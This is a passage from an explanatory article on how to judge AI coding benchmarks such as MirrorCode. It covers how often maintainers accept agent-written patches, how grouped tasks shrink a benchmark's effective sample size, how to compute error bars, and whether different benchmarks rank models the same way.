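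Some of the rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others didn't solve the problem or broke other code. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer could respond to the maintainers' comments. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems, and the newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now a year old. The result therefore shows that the tests missed a lot, but it doesn't show that AI systems can't write acceptable code.

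METR's sample also doesn't show how a maintainer would judge a whole program from MirrorCode. The human patches in it changed about 17 lines on average, and a reviewer could compare each one with the surrounding code. A new program of several thousand lines has no existing conventions to break, but its design can go wrong in many more places.

Results from everyday projects are mixed. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examines 8,106 fixes by five coding agents. Maintainers accepted many of them, but a substantial share stayed open or were closed without being merged, often because tests failed or the fix was incomplete. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) reports that developers accepted most AI-written changes to build files (the scripts that turn source code into a program), made few edits to them and sometimes praised them.

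Acceptance is an imperfect measure too. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) found that maintainers accepted fewer changes when an agent's involvement was visible, but not when it was hidden. Maintainers may have checked the labelled changes more closely, or developers may have supervised those agents less. In *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026), faster and more frequent acceptance of agents' fixes didn't consistently correspond to better code.

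### How many independent tasks a benchmark has

Even for closely similar work, MirrorCode's 132 public tasks provide less evidence than 132 independent tasks would, because each program supplies six related tasks.

Statisticians describe this with the correlation *r* between results in the same group. If one result has a variance of *σ*², the sum of *m* results in a group has a variance of *mσ*²(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*). The factor in brackets, called the design effect, would be 1 if the results were independent. A benchmark with *n* tasks in groups of *m* is therefore about as precise as one with this many independent tasks:

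*n*ₑ = *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

With 132 tasks in groups of six and *r* = 0.8, this gives 132/(1 + 5 × 0.8) = 26.4. The table shows the results for other values of *r* and the standard error for a model that solves half of the tasks.

| Correlation *r* | Effective number of tasks | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 132 | 4.4 points |
| 0.3 | 53 | 6.9 points |
| 0.5 | 38 | 8.1 points |
| 0.8 | 26 | 9.7 points |
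| 1 | 22 | 10.7 points |

The value of 0.8 is only an illustration. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports measurements for a somewhat similar benchmark, MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten human languages. For an Anthropic model, accounting for this grouping made the standard error 1.88 times as large as the usual formula gave. That corresponds to a design effect of 3.5 and an *r* of about 0.28, so the 2,500 questions count as about 700 independent ones. With the same *r*, MirrorCode's 132 tasks would count as 55. MirrorCode's *r* is probably higher, because finding out what a program does is the same work in Go as in Ada.

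Translating every program into a hundred languages would add the equivalent of only about one task. As *m* grows, the effective number of tasks approaches the number of groups divided by *r*, which is 27.5 for 22 programs and *r* = 0.8.

The same limit applies to puzzle templates. If *r* were 0.3, GSM-Symbolic's 5,000 questions from 100 templates would count as 318 independent questions, and a million questions from the same templates would count as 333. Even a weak correlation can greatly reduce a test's effective size when the groups are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that with 25 prompts per template and an *r* of 0.1, a test's effective size is 29% of its nominal size.

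Repeating attempts also has a limit, because it reduces the variance from a model's chance successes and failures on each task but not the variance from the choice of tasks. In Miller's example, where task difficulty is evenly spread, three attempts per task reduce the variance of the score by 44%, and no number of attempts can reduce it by more than two thirds. Repeated AI judgements can be even less useful. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) finds that ten ratings of the same answer by one AI judge are worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

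Corrected error bars can still be too narrow if there are few groups. *GYROval* (2026) gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum for the standard correction, but MirrorCode has 25 programs and its leaderboard has 15. In the simulations of *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups explicitly gave reliable intervals at every sample size.

The difference between two models' scores is less uncertain when both models are tested on the same programs. If each score has a standard error of 10 points, the difference would have a standard error of 14.1 points on separate tests, but 7.7 points on the same test if the models' results had a correlation of 0.7. A 12-point lead on the same test would then be about one and a half standard errors, which could still be due to chance.

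All these calculations concern new programs of the same kind. Researchers who tested a model on a thousand unrelated command-line programs could measure precisely how often it rebuilds such programs, but they would learn nothing about how it handles a customer's vague request.

### Agreement with other benchmarks

Researchers can partly test whether a score carries over to other work by comparing it with results on other benchmarks. *EvalBuilder* (2026) uses pairwise accuracy, the share of model pairs that a generated benchmark ranks in the same order as an established one. Suppose three models score 80%, 60% and 40% on the established benchmark, and 50%, 45% and 47% on the generated one. Two of the three pairs are in the same order, so pairwise accuracy is 67%. The scores also span 40 points on the established benchmark but only 5 on the generated one. Pairwise accuracy ignores the size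 of these gaps, so a benchmark can rank models correctly and still give a poor idea of how much each can do.

*The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) tests how well models write tree-structured expressions as text and then recover the structure from the text. Models that did well on this also tended to do well on programming benchmarks, while the correlation with mathematics was the weakest. One would expect this if the task measures something specific to code. But each comparison uses only seven to ten models, and with seven, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant.

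Two unrelated tests may also produce similar rankings if the models span several years, because newer models are better than older ones at almost everything. Comparing models released at about the same time is more informative, and MirrorCode and SlopCodeBench rank two such models in opposite order. Claude Opus 4.7 led GPT-5.5 by 12 points on MirrorCode. On SlopCodeBench, GPT-5.5 passed every test at 14.8% of the stages, compared with 8.2% for Opus 4.7.

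Two models are too few to show how well the benchmarks agree, especially since each used its own company's scaffold on SlopCodeBench. The two scored nearly the same on the tests of core features, with 66.8% for GPT-5.5 and 65.8% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5's lead came from the tests of rarer cases, error handling, and features that had worked at earlier stages.
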